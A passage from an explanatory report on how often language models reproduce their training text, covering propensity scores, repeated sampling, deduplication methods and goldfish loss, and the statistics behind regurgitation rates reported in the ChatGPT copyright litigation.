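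Code accounts for much of OLMo 3's 41.4%, since 82% of its prompt-free outputs looked like code. Among the rest, the rate of long matches was 8.7%, compared with 6.3% for natural-language outputs after training prefixes. For Comma, the rates were 10.7% without a prompt and 7.9% after prefixes. Without code, the prompt-free rates were still at least as high as the prefix rates, but the gap was much smaller for OLMo 3.

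### A score for the gap, and what it hides

Barmina and colleagues summarise each comparison in a propensity score:

score = p / (p + c)

Here *p* is the amount of training text the model reproduces when given some non-adversarial input, and *c* is the amount it reproduces when given training prefixes. A score of 0.5 means the two amounts are equal, and a lower score means training prefixes lead to more reproduction.

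The main version of the score uses near-verbatim recall, measured here as a share of the output rather than of a book, and averaged over all retrieved documents. Comma's results follow.

| Input | p | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.55 |
| One common word | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.54 |
| Everyday sentence | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.07 |
| Related sentence | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.10 |

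For the first row, 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.029) is about 0.55. The 95% confidence interval, 0.49 to 0.61, includes 0.5, so Comma may not copy more without a prompt than with a training prefix. Only OLMo 3 with no prompt, at 0.74, had an interval entirely above 0.5.

The score doesn't measure how much a model copies. A model that copies in 0.01% of its outputs with both inputs scores 0.5, and so does one that copies in 40%. The score can also rise when nothing has changed for users. Suppose a model copies in 1% of ordinary outputs and 4% of outputs after training prefixes, which gives a score of 0.2. If its developer halves the rate after training prefixes and the ordinary rate stays at 1%, the score rises to 0.33, although the model now copies less overall.

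The score is unstable when *p* and *c* are small. With *p* at 0.002 and *c* at 0.004, adding 0.001 to *p* raises the score from 0.33 to 0.43. If both values are ten times as large, the same increase raises the score only to 0.34. The score also depends on how copying is measured. Comma's prompt-free score is 0.55 for near-verbatim recall but 0.24 if the team counts only outputs that appear in full in a training document. For these reasons, Barmina and colleagues always report *p* and *c* beside the score. Readers who want to know how often copying happens need only *p*.

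### One output or ten

The usual prefix test takes one output per passage and removes the randomness with which most chatbots draw tokens. If a single random draw reproduces a passage with probability *q*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* draws is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Jamie Hayes and colleagues, who proposed this approach in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example in which the standard test misses a passage the model can produce. The model Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation, but it rated the correct next token only second most likely. Always taking the most likely token therefore never produces the passage. Random draws produce it 16.2% of the time, so ten draws have an 83% chance of producing it at least once.

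Hayes and colleagues then tested a smaller version, Pythia 2.8B, on 10,000 passages from a collection of company emails in its training data. The standard test extracted 1.3% of them. With enough random draws, the figure rose to a maximum of 9.04%. Few of the additional passages were lucky guesses, because the model very rarely reproduced emails it had not seen, even after hundreds of thousands of draws.

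The standard test can also overstate what someone who asks only once will see. It took about 17 draws before 1.3% of the passages had at least an even chance of appearing. Hayes and colleagues conclude that published prefix rates may exaggerate what users encounter. The number of draws can also change which model looks worse. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B in the standard test but a lower one under repeated sampling.

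Barmina and colleagues drew ten outputs from each prompt, so their results show both views.

| Input | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Related sentence | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Training prefix | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |

The order stays the same when the team counts prompts with at least one long match in ten draws instead of counting outputs, but the gap narrows. For Comma, training prefixes led to long matches about 14 times as often as everyday sentences by the output count, and five times as often by the prompt count. If every training prefix had the same 13.6% chance of leading to a match on each draw, 77% would have led to at least one in ten draws. Only 35.9% did, so the copying must be concentrated in a minority of prefixes that lead to it repeatedly. Everyday sentences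 seldom lead to a long match more than once or twice in ten draws.

The first column is closer to an individual user's situation, but a rightsholder may care more about the second, because a popular chatbot answers similar questions many times a day.

### Copies of the wrong document

A prefix test normally counts only the true continuation of the document that supplied the opening. Barmina and colleagues found the next 50 tokens of that document in 1.0–2.2% of outputs, but 9.0–13.6% of the same outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens with something in the corpus. The true continuation can therefore account for only about a tenth to a sixth of the outputs with long matches, and the team concludes that most long matches came from other documents.

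This happens because an opening of 50 tokens often fits many documents. For example, if the opening is the header of a program file with an unusual licence, the model may instead reproduce the most common licence word for word. The standard test records a failure, although the output is a copy. The outputs were also up to 256 tokens long, so a match could begin after the first 50. Some of these later matches may still come from the source document, if the model skipped a few words and then resumed the text.

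Carlini and colleagues found the same thing in 2022. For passages that occurred about 100 times in the corpus, 15.8% of outputs matched the true continuation, but 32.6% appeared somewhere in the corpus. They relied on matches to the true continuation because searching the whole corpus took too much computation at the time.

Whether deliberate extraction tests predict what appears in ordinary use therefore depends on the scoring rule. Under the usual rule, the prefix test gives a rate of 1.0–2.2%, about the same as the 1.4–2.8% of outputs that contain any long match after a related sentence. The prefix rate is several times as high when outputs are checked against the whole corpus. Published prefix rates and rates from ordinary use are probably based on different counts.

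### From base models to chatbots

The PropMe study didn't include real requests, which often name a book, an author or a topic without quoting any text. Barmina and colleagues place such prompts between their related sentences and their training prefixes. A chatbot's answer can also be much longer than 256 tokens, which gives the model more opportunities to copy. The 50-token threshold excludes most of the short matches that make up the 8–15% overlap in chatbot text, so the everyday rates of 0.4–0.9% aren't evidence for or against that estimate.

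The larger uncertainty is the effect of assistant training. Further training on other text reduces copying somewhat. DFM Decoder's additional training was only 1.5% of Comma's, and its rate of long matches with Common Pile when prompted with prefixes from the training text was 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for Comma. However, DFM Decoder is still a base model, and training a model to answer questions changes its behaviour in other ways.

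Studies disagree on whether assistant training makes models repeat more or less text. In Chen and colleagues' creative writing experiments, an assistant repeated about half as many 11-word strings as the base model it came from. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) reports the opposite. Its Creativity Index is higher for texts that share fewer phrases with the web, and the index fell by an average of 30.1% after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of assistant training. The index combines several phrase lengths, so both results could be right if assistants use more stock phrases but fewer long copied passages, though neither study tested that explanation.

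Assistant training doesn't erase the earlier behaviour either. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Llama assistant, given only a start marker, reverted to writing text like its original training data. The experiment didn't measure exact copying, and chatbot users would rarely create these conditions, because the product adds instructions and formatting around each request. The result suggests that text generated by an assistant without a prompt would reveal more about the underlying model than about the assistant's answers to users.

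A direct test would prompt one assistant with both training prefixes and logged user requests, then search its complete training data for matches to the outputs. Barmina and colleagues left this for later work because they would also have to index the assistant-training data and separate its effects from those of the original corpus.

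## How far does removing duplicate training text reduce reproduction?

Licences, code templates and other standard texts make up much of what base models copy, and they occur many times in training corpora. Training on each copy can make the model more likely to produce the same text. If repetition is the main cause of reproduction, developers could prevent much of that reproduction by removing the extra copies before training, which is called deduplication. Experiments with small models show large reductions, but most of them gave the model either no prompt or the opening of a training document, so the effect on answers to everyday requests is less certain.

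### How programs find duplicates

Identical documents are easy to find. Documents that share only a few paragraphs, or differ in a few words, are harder. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, developed a method for each of these cases. Two invented adverts show how they work:

- "book your cheap flight to Oslo today and save"
- "book your cheap flight to Rome today and save"

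The first method looks for exact shared passages. A program joins all the documents into one long text and builds a suffix array, a sorted list of the text's suffixes. Sorting puts the suffixes that start with "book your cheap flight to" in neighbouring rows, so the program can find shared passages in one pass by comparing each row with the next. These two rows share five words. If the minimum length is four words, the program deletes those five from one of the adverts, leaving "Rome today and save". Both adverts keep the shared ending "today and save" because it has only three words. Lee and colleagues set the minimum at 50 tokens.

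The second method, MinHash, compares whole documents. It splits each advert into overlapping word pairs ("book your", "your cheap" and so on). Each advert has eight pairs. Six of these occur in both, and there are ten different pairs in total. The similarity of the two adverts, called the Jaccard index, is the number of shared pairs divided by the total:

J = 6 / 10 = 0.6

Calculating this for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take far too long. C4, a collection of web text that Lee and colleagues studied, has 360 million documents, which make about 65 quadrillion pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every word pair a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each document. The table shows two such functions with invented values.

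| Word pair | Advert | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| book your | both | 62 | 35 |
| your cheap | both | 17 | 81 |
| cheap flight | both | 48 | 29 |
| flight to | both | 90 | 54 |
| today and | both | 56 | 20 |
| and save | both | 39 | 78 |
| to Oslo | Oslo | 33 | 12 |
| Oslo today | Oslo | 71 | 66 |
| to Rome | Rome | 25 | 47 |
| Rome today | Rome | 84 | 93 |

Under the first function, the smallest number in both adverts is 17, so the signatures match. Under the second, the smallest number is 12 for Oslo and 20 for Rome, so they differ. Each of the ten pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the signatures match only if that pair occurs in both adverts, so the chance of a match is 6 in 10, the same as the Jaccard index.

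Lee and colleagues used sequences of five tokens instead of word pairs, and 9,000 values per document in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become candidates if all 20 values agree in at least one group. For a Jaccard index of *s*, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that MinHash selects a pair of documents as candidates is 1.6% for a Jaccard index of 0.6, 30% for 0.7 and 99.5% for 0.8. The program then calculates the edit distance between the candidates and treats them as duplicates if they are more than 80% similar. The two adverts would pass this second check, since only one word in nine differs, but MinHash would rarely select them as candidates. In a document of 500 tokens, one changed token lowers the index only to about 0.98, so MinHash would almost certainly find the copy.

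C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but the exact method still found 7.18% of the dataset's tokens in duplicate passages. One 61-word sentence about wedding ideas occurred 61,036 times. MinHash identified 3.04% of the documents as near-duplicates, many of them computer-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates.

### The first experiments

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model generated 100,000 texts of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that were part of a passage of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched the training data.

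| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Exact duplicate passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one pass through the data and 6 to 9 after two. The factor fell partly because both deduplicated models copied more after the second pass. A second pass exposes the model to every passage again, including those that occur only once. Deduplication didn't make the models worse at predicting new text.

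For *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had several models write text with no prompt and counted how often each 100-character string from the training data appeared in the output. On average, the models produced a string that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

This explains why a small amount of duplicate text can account for most of what a model copies. Suppose a corpus contains a million passages that occur once and 10,000 of the same length that occur ten times. The repeated passages make up only 9% of the corpus, but at the rate Kandpal and colleagues found, the model would reproduce them ten times as often as all the others combined. They also found that doubling the number of passes through the training data roughly tripled copying at every level of duplication.

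Kandpal and colleagues then tested two of Lee and colleagues' models, counting only longer matches. In a million texts, the model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different 400-character strings from the training data. The model trained without exact duplicates produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. The strings can overlap, so one long passage can account for many of them. The result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one, because the models were the same.

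In a 2022 study using prefix tests, Carlini and colleagues also found that the extractable share rose steadily with the number of copies. It rose with model size too, by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters in a sample weighted towards repeated text. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, they gave the same test to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that was trained on them.

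Carlini and colleagues tested the models trained by Lee and colleagues. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the model trained without exact duplicates completed 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on everything. The benefit disappeared for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that near-duplicates of these passages survived the cleaning. A widely copied text is likely to exist in many slightly different versions, so the passages that models are most likely to repeat are also the hardest to deduplicate completely.

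### Inserting text a known number of times

Frequently repeated text differs from other text in more than its number of copies. Carlini and colleagues found that one type of model memorised C4 passages with 138–158 copies more often than those with 159–196, because the first group was mostly blank space. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting new passages into the training data and choosing how many copies of each to include.

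In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) studied Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They resumed training from an intermediate version twice, once with the original data and once with added passages. When they inserted a passage only once, and each training step used 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most 12 tokens of it on average. That number fell as the steps became larger, and Pythia's original training used 1,024 examples per step.

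Huang and colleagues also looked for passages that Pythia had apparently memorised after seeing them very rarely. Of the memorised passages they sampled, 94% occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They examined the other 6% by hand:

| Type of passage | Share |
|---|---|
| Template whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | 54% |
| Variant of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
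| Pattern, such as a number sequence | 17% |
| Combination of common patterns | 8% |

In an example from a Stanford AI Lab blog post, Pythia completed a list of medical abbreviations with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the words that followed, although the passage occurred only once in the training data. An earlier version of the model, which had not yet been trained on that passage, completed it too. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation after a single exposure is probably an illusion. Their evidence supports this for ordinary passages and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also found that larger and better-trained models memorised longer passages, so the conclusion may not hold for the much larger models behind today's chatbots.

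Memorisation also depends on the size of the corpus and on when the copies appear in training, so the number of copies is not enough to predict it. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies and exam questions up to 256 times, choosing the number of copies for each text at random. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus. The smaller model had forgotten the texts by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter. It memorised more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

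Wei and colleagues recommend using larger corpora and placing sensitive text early in training. A larger corpus dilutes a text only if the number of copies doesn't grow with it. A leaked password may appear once no matter how much of the web a company collects, but a corpus with five times as many web pages may contain five times as many copies of a software licence.

The number of copies that seems necessary also depends on the test. For passages from Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens assigned measurably higher probabilities to texts with four copies, but began to reproduce them exactly only at 16 copies. A passage can therefore affect the model's probabilities without being likely to appear in an answer.

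### Altered copies

Deduplication would be less effective if a model could memorise a passage from several slightly different versions. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested this by inserting artificial 100-token passages into books and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the resulting text. Each passage appeared ten times, either as exact copies or with some tokens replaced in every copy but the first.

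The test measured how well the model's probabilities distinguished passages in its training data from similar passages outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Ten copies, 4 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.87 |
| Ten copies, 32 tokens replaced in nine of them | 0.68 |

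Copies with four changes produced about nine tenths of the gain that identical copies did. If the changes are evenly spread, no two copies share a run of 50 tokens, so the exact method would leave all ten in the corpus. MinHash compares whole documents, so it would also miss the copies if they were in otherwise different books.

Altered copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues searched the Pile for passages that occur more than once and found that almost 30% of them also have a near-duplicate with at most four changed tokens. This supports Carlini and colleagues' explanation of why deduplication didn't help with some passages. It also fits the earlier retraining experiment, in which a model still completed 40% of the test passages after researchers removed every exact copy. However, the score in the table measures recognition and doesn't require the model to output any of the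 passages.

### Matches that occur only once

Barmina and colleagues took outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens and counted how often the first 50 tokens of the longest match occurred in the training corpus. The table shows the median count.

| Input | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 25 | 66 | 4 | 18 |
| One common word | 28 | 149 | 4 | 26 |
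| Everyday sentence | 10 | 11 | 5 | 21 |
| Related sentence | 14 | 12 | 5 | 36 |
| Training prefix | 25 | 36 | 5 | 71 |

A typical long match therefore has many copies, but not every match does. When the team counted only text with no exact duplicates in the training data, 6.6% of Comma's outputs without a prompt contained a long match, compared with 5.1% when it was prompted with training prefixes. A breakdown by the longest match in each output implies lower figures, about 3.2% and 2.6%, perhaps because an output can contain several long matches.

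This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but text that occurs once in a corpus may have reached the model several times. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a corpus of 464 billion, so it went through the data more than four times on average. The count of occurrences also includes only exact copies, so a page from a template that differs from thousands of others in one name can contain a 50-token string that occurs nowhere else. The result shows that a model can repeat text with no exact duplicate in the corpus, but not that it can memorise a distinctive passage after seeing it once.

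The prefix test gave similar results. Of the 1,000 test passages, 26 had at least ten copies and 938 had one. Comma wrote the true continuation in 48.5% of outputs for the first group and 0.9% for the second. The 26 passages account for about 59% of the successful outputs, and the 938 for about 39%. Removing the repeated passages would therefore eliminate much, but far from all, of the copying in this test.

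### Duplicates in the searched corpus

Removing near-duplicates from the searched corpus can also change the measurement without changing the model, because each version contains slightly different strings that an output might match. If a model writes the 2019 version of a legal notice and the corpus now contains only the 2021 version, one long exact match may become two short ones. Removing identical copies hardly affects the result, because one copy is enough to find an exact match.

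Some scores give repeated text extra weight. Barmina and colleagues averaged near-verbatim recall over all retrieved documents, up to ten per span, so an output that copies a common licence can count ten times as often as one that copies a unique page. A prefix test with randomly chosen documents has a similar bias, since a text with 100 copies is 100 times as likely to be sampled as a text with one.

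To isolate the effect on the model, researchers should check the outputs of models trained with and without duplicates against the same original corpus. Otherwise, the model trained without duplicates could show a lower rate partly because its outputs were checked against fewer strings.

### Training without predicting every token

Developers can also leave the duplicates in place and change what the model learns from them. The Apertus models used an objective called the goldfish loss, which leaves out a fixed share of the tokens:

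loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the positions i in G

Here *p* is the probability of the correct token *xᵢ* given the tokens before it, and G is the set of positions included in the loss. The model still receives the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

The program must leave out the same tokens each time a passage occurs, or the model would eventually learn them all. It therefore hashes the few tokens before each position and omits the position if the result falls in a chosen range, so identical copies have the same gaps. When the model later writes the passage, it has to guess the token at each gap. If one token in 50 is missing and the model guesses each missing token correctly half of the time, it will write a 500-token passage exactly in about one attempt in 1,000.

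The method protects short passages less well, because a run of 50 tokens has only one gap on average, and the missing token may be as easy to guess as "the". Even a wrong guess may change only one word, in which case an exact-match search would show a large improvement although the model had still reproduced most of the passage. The Apertus test avoided this problem by measuring similarity, and the models still showed no sign of copying.

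That result is more impressive than the reductions from deduplication, but the test used inserted books with identical copies, which suit the method best. On the web, a changed word or space just before a gap can change the hash, so the program may omit a different token in each version. The model could then learn the entire passage by combining versions, and the findings on altered copies suggest that models can do this. The size of the corpus may also have helped, because Apertus was trained on trillions of tokens and the Hubble experiments show that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus.

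### Everyday requests

None of these experiments gave the same everyday requests to two assistants, one trained with duplicates and one without. Lee and colleagues did prompt their models, but with the first 32 tokens of web documents. When the document had duplicates in the training data, the model trained on the original C4 gave a near-exact copy of the continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but still more often than they did for unique documents.

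The closest evidence comes from the everyday sentences in Barmina and colleagues' study. The long matches that followed these sentences had median copy counts of 5 to 21, so duplication seems to matter there too. But each median is based on only 37 to 94 outputs, and the team didn't train a model without the duplicates for comparison.

The Hubble biographies show how much the prompt can matter. When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing personal detail if the prompt contained most of the biography. It did so much less often when the prompt contained only the person's name, which is closer to what a user might type. A passage might therefore need fewer copies to become extractable than to appear in an ordinary answer.

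Deduplication would probably do little to reduce the 8–15% overlap in chatbot text. Most of that overlap comes from matches of 50 to 99 characters, or about 12 to 24 tokens, and the exact method deletes only repeats of at least 50 tokens. It would remove extra copies of a licence but leave a phrase about the setting sun's warm orange glow in every story that uses it.

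## How uncertain are the published rates, and can they be compared?

Published estimates of unprompted reproduction run from 15% down to a few millionths of one percent. The table lists the main ones.

| Result | Unit | Text searched for | Match threshold | Model or product | Who did the work and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15% | Characters | 10 terabytes of web text | 50 characters | Eleven chatbots from 2024 | Aerni and colleagues; Swiss public funds, with credits from Google and OpenAI |
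| 0.4–0.9% | Outputs after an everyday sentence | Complete training corpora | 50 tokens | Three base models | Barmina and colleagues, University of Southern Denmark |
| About 1% | Code suggestions | Copilot's training set | About 150 characters | GitHub Copilot | GitHub |
| 0.009% | Code suggestions | Copilot's training code | 60 code "words", then sorting by hand | GitHub Copilot, 2021 trial | GitHub |
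| 0.00012% | Conversations | 10.8 million news articles | Not stated | ChatGPT | Expert for OpenAI |
| 0.00007% | Conversations | 212 books | Not stated | ChatGPT | Expert for OpenAI |
| 0.00003% | Conversations | 212 books | Not stated | ChatGPT | Expert for the authors |
| 0.00029% | Conversations | 212 books | 30 words | Microsoft Copilot | Expert for the authors |
| 0 of 68,000 | Answers | News articles, with prompts about 710 of them | Not stated | GPT models | Expert for OpenAI |

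No two rows from different research teams agree on the unit, the text searched for and the threshold.

### From 15% to 0.0001%

The highest rate in the table is more than 100,000 times the rate for news articles in ChatGPT conversations. Changing one measurement choice at a time shows how both rates can be correct.

| Choice | Approximate rate |
|---|---|
| Share of characters in web matches of at least 50 characters | 8–15% |
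| Share of answers with at least one such match | 68% |
| Share of answers with a web match of at least 30 words | 0.75% |
| Share of conversations with such a match | 3.5% |
| The same, counting only matches with the publishers' articles | 0.013% |
| Rate found in the ChatGPT logs | 0.00012% |

The first change raises the rate because a single matching phrase is enough to count the whole answer. The longer threshold then lowers it by a factor of about 90. The 0.75% is a rough estimate from Aerni and colleagues' published curve of match lengths. OpenAI gives no threshold for its news count, so 30 words is a guess based on the lengths of the passages it reports.

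Counting conversations instead of responses raises the rate again. The 20 million ChatGPT conversations contain 95 million responses, an average of 4.75 each. If each response had an independent 0.75% chance of containing a match, about 3.5% of conversations would contain at least one.

The next step is to replace the web with the publishers' archives. If the 10.8 million articles average 600 words, they contain about 36 billion characters, or about 1/280 of a 10-terabyte collection. A model that copied evenly from the whole collection would match the articles 1/280 as often as it matched the web, a rate of 0.013%.

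The estimate and the logs still differ by a factor of about 100. Likely reasons include the small number of duplicates of old news articles, ChatGPT's refusals and output filter, and the differences between its users' requests and the researchers' tasks. The calculation can't show how much each contributes, but both results could be correct.

OpenAI's rate would be even lower if it were measured as a share of characters, like the 8–15%, so the difference in units doesn't explain why it is the lower figure. If the average response in the logs has 1,000 characters and the average copied passage has 30 words, the 24 passages make up about 0.000004% of all characters.

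The published rate would be much higher with a narrower denominator. According to OpenAI, more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000 that did. If the 24 passages all came from different conversations in that group, the rate within the group would be at least 1.2%, or 10,000 times the published figure. The 1.2% is only an illustration, but a rate among conversations about the news measures something different from a rate among all conversations, in most of which ChatGPT had no reason to quote a newspaper.

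### Sampling error in a count of 24

Even in a sample of 20 million conversations, the precision of a rate for rare events depends mainly on how many events the sample contains. Another sample of the same size might have contained 18 passages or 31.

The Poisson distribution describes this variation for events that are rare and independent of one another. If a sample of a given size contains λ events on average, the chance of finding exactly *k* in one such sample is

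P(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

A 95% interval covers the values of λ that are reasonably compatible with the count. For a count of 24, it runs from 15.4, the λ at which 24 or more events would occur 2.5% of the time, to 35.7, the λ at which 24 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing by 20 million conversations gives 0.8 to 1.8 passages per million. The approximation k ± 1.96√k gives 14.4 to 33.6 events, which is close enough for most purposes.

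The relative error shrinks with the square root of the count, so halving it takes about four times as many conversations. The 120 million conversations that the publishers first requested would have reduced the margin from about 40% to about 16%.

GitHub's 2021 trial is a useful check on the Poisson method because GitHub published its own interval. The trial found 41 recitations in 396 user weeks. The Poisson method gives an interval of one recitation every 7 to 13.5 weeks, almost the same as GitHub's 7 to 13.

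The interval can also show when a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI says that the authors' expert searched a "larger, overlapping sample" for the 212 books. If the 20 million conversations searched by OpenAI's expert are all among those 108 million, about 6 of the 31 passages found by the authors' expert should come from them. OpenAI's expert found 14. If both experts had applied the same rule and the rate were the same throughout the logs, the probability of finding 14 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. The experts probably counted different things, or ChatGPT repeated the books more often in the 20 million conversations than in the rest.

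### When the test finds nothing

OpenAI's expert found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 articles. That doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of finding nothing in *n* answers is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no matches in *n* answers falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so any rate above 3/*n* would probably have produced at least one match. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 68,000 answers, the upper bound is 3/68,000, or 0.0044%.

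But the 68,000 answers aren't independent. About 96 of them concern each article, and if the model hasn't memorised that article, none of the 96 will contain a match. The extra answers then add almost no information about other articles. In the extreme case, where all answers about an article have the same result, the test has only 710 independent units and the bound is 3/710, or 0.4%.

Most clustered data falls between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of observations by a factor that depends on the size of the clusters:

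effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of answers per article, and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 68,000 answers carry about as much information as 6,500 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.05%. ρ can't be estimated from a test that found no matches, so the cautious choice is to use the number of articles as the sample size.

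The right unit also depends on the question. The large number of answers is useful for a claim about these 710 articles, because it covers the model's randomness and some variety in prompt wording. But the number of articles matters more for a claim about all 10.8 million.

The same problem affects a second experiment by OpenAI's expert, who used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts and extracted an average of 2.3% of each targeted work. OpenAI says he targeted only 19 works, one from each news outlet. Another 9,400 prompts about those 19 works would make their average more precise, but we would still know little about the rest of the archives.

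Clustering could widen the interval for the chat logs too. One user may have asked for the same passage several times, or many users may have received the same famous sentence. OpenAI reports 24 "instances" but doesn't say how many users or different passages they involve. If they came from eight users with three each, the interval would be based on eight independent events and would run from about 0.5 to 2.4 per million instead of 0.8 to 1.8.

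Barmina and colleagues account for clustering by resampling prompts. They collected ten outputs for each of 1,000 prompts, so they draw 1,000 prompts at random with replacement, keep all ten outputs of each, and recalculate the result. They repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If a few prompts account for most of the copying, this interval is wide. Drawing individual outputs instead would treat ten answers to one prompt as independent evidence. Resampling fails when there are no matches, because every new sample also has none, so the rule of three is still needed there.

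### Errors in the search

The intervals above assume that the search finds every copy and nothing else. Real searches miss some copies and flag some text that isn't copied, which changes the rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real copies that the search finds. The false-positive rate is the share of conversations without a copy that it flags anyway. In the invented example below, 400 of 20 million conversations contain a copied passage, a true rate of 20 per million.

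| | Loose search | Strict search |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Real copies found | 360 | 20 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 0 |
| Observed rate per million | 118 | 1 |

The loose search overstates the true rate almost sixfold. It wrongly flags only 0.01% of conversations without a copy, but there are so many of these conversations that 85% of its hits are false. The strict search has no false hits but understates the rate by a factor of 20.

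The same false-positive rate barely affects the estimate for a common event. If 10% of conversations contained a copy, the loose search would report 9.01%, and false alarms would account for only 0.01 percentage points of that. For the 8–15% overlap, the larger problem is chance matches, which are correct findings in a measure of existing wording but false positives in a measure of memorisation.

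The court counts are too low for false positives to have inflated them by much in absolute terms. Even if all 24 news passages were coincidences, the false-positive rate would be only about one per million conversations. The hits are also few enough for both sides to examine individually. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's expert reviewed all 68 alleged regurgitations in the parties' opening expert reports, which came from 108 million conversations. He concluded that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of them.

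Missed copies are harder to assess, since nobody can read the other 100 million conversations. Researchers can instead plant known copies and check how many the search finds. Barmina and colleagues did this with 360 excerpts from training documents, and their program found the exact text of every one. By the rule of three, it could still miss up to 0.8% of such excerpts. But the excerpts came from only 90 documents, so a cautious bound is 3/90, or 3.3%. Both bounds apply only to exact copies, so a test for the chat logs should also include passages with changed words, missing punctuation and redacted names.

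If researchers know both error rates, they can turn the formula round:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For rare events, this correction works only if researchers know the false-positive rate very precisely. With the loose search above, an error of 1 in 100,000 in that rate would shift the corrected result by about 11 per million, more than half of the true value. Checking the hits by hand is usually better.

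### A low rate and a large total

One passage in 833,000 conversations is rare for any one user, but a service with a billion conversations a day would produce 1,200 such passages daily.

The number of ChatGPT conversations isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of messages. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* gives OpenAI's latest official figure as more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At 4.75 responses per conversation, that is about 530 million conversations and 630 copied passages a day.

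The message count is probably out of date. Panto, a software company, traces a similar figure to a paper on ChatGPT use, which reported 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the total has since passed 1 billion, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people use the product more often over time. If a billion weekly users each sent as many messages as the average user did in 2025, they would have about 770 million conversations a day, containing about 930 copied passages. Including sampling error, the range is roughly 400–1,400 passages a day.

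These totals cover only the publishers' articles and assume that today's ChatGPT repeats them as often as the older versions in the logs did.

Someone who sends 26 messages a week, the average in 2025, has about 280 conversations a year and would wait nearly 3,000 years for one of these passages. At the same rate, the publishers together would have between 230,000 and 340,000 passages copied a year. The individual figure is more useful to a user deciding whether to check an answer for copied news text, while the total matters more to a publisher whose articles reach readers through other services. The total can also rise while the rate falls. If the rate halves and the number of conversations triples, users receive 50% more copied passages.

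### Which results can outsiders check?

Outsiders can't repeat the searches that found the lowest rates. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that a protective order covers the anonymised conversations, which limits who may see them. The order protects users' privacy, but it leaves readers to rely on the lawyers' summaries. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample leaves out temporary and deleted chats, so even someone with access couldn't check those.

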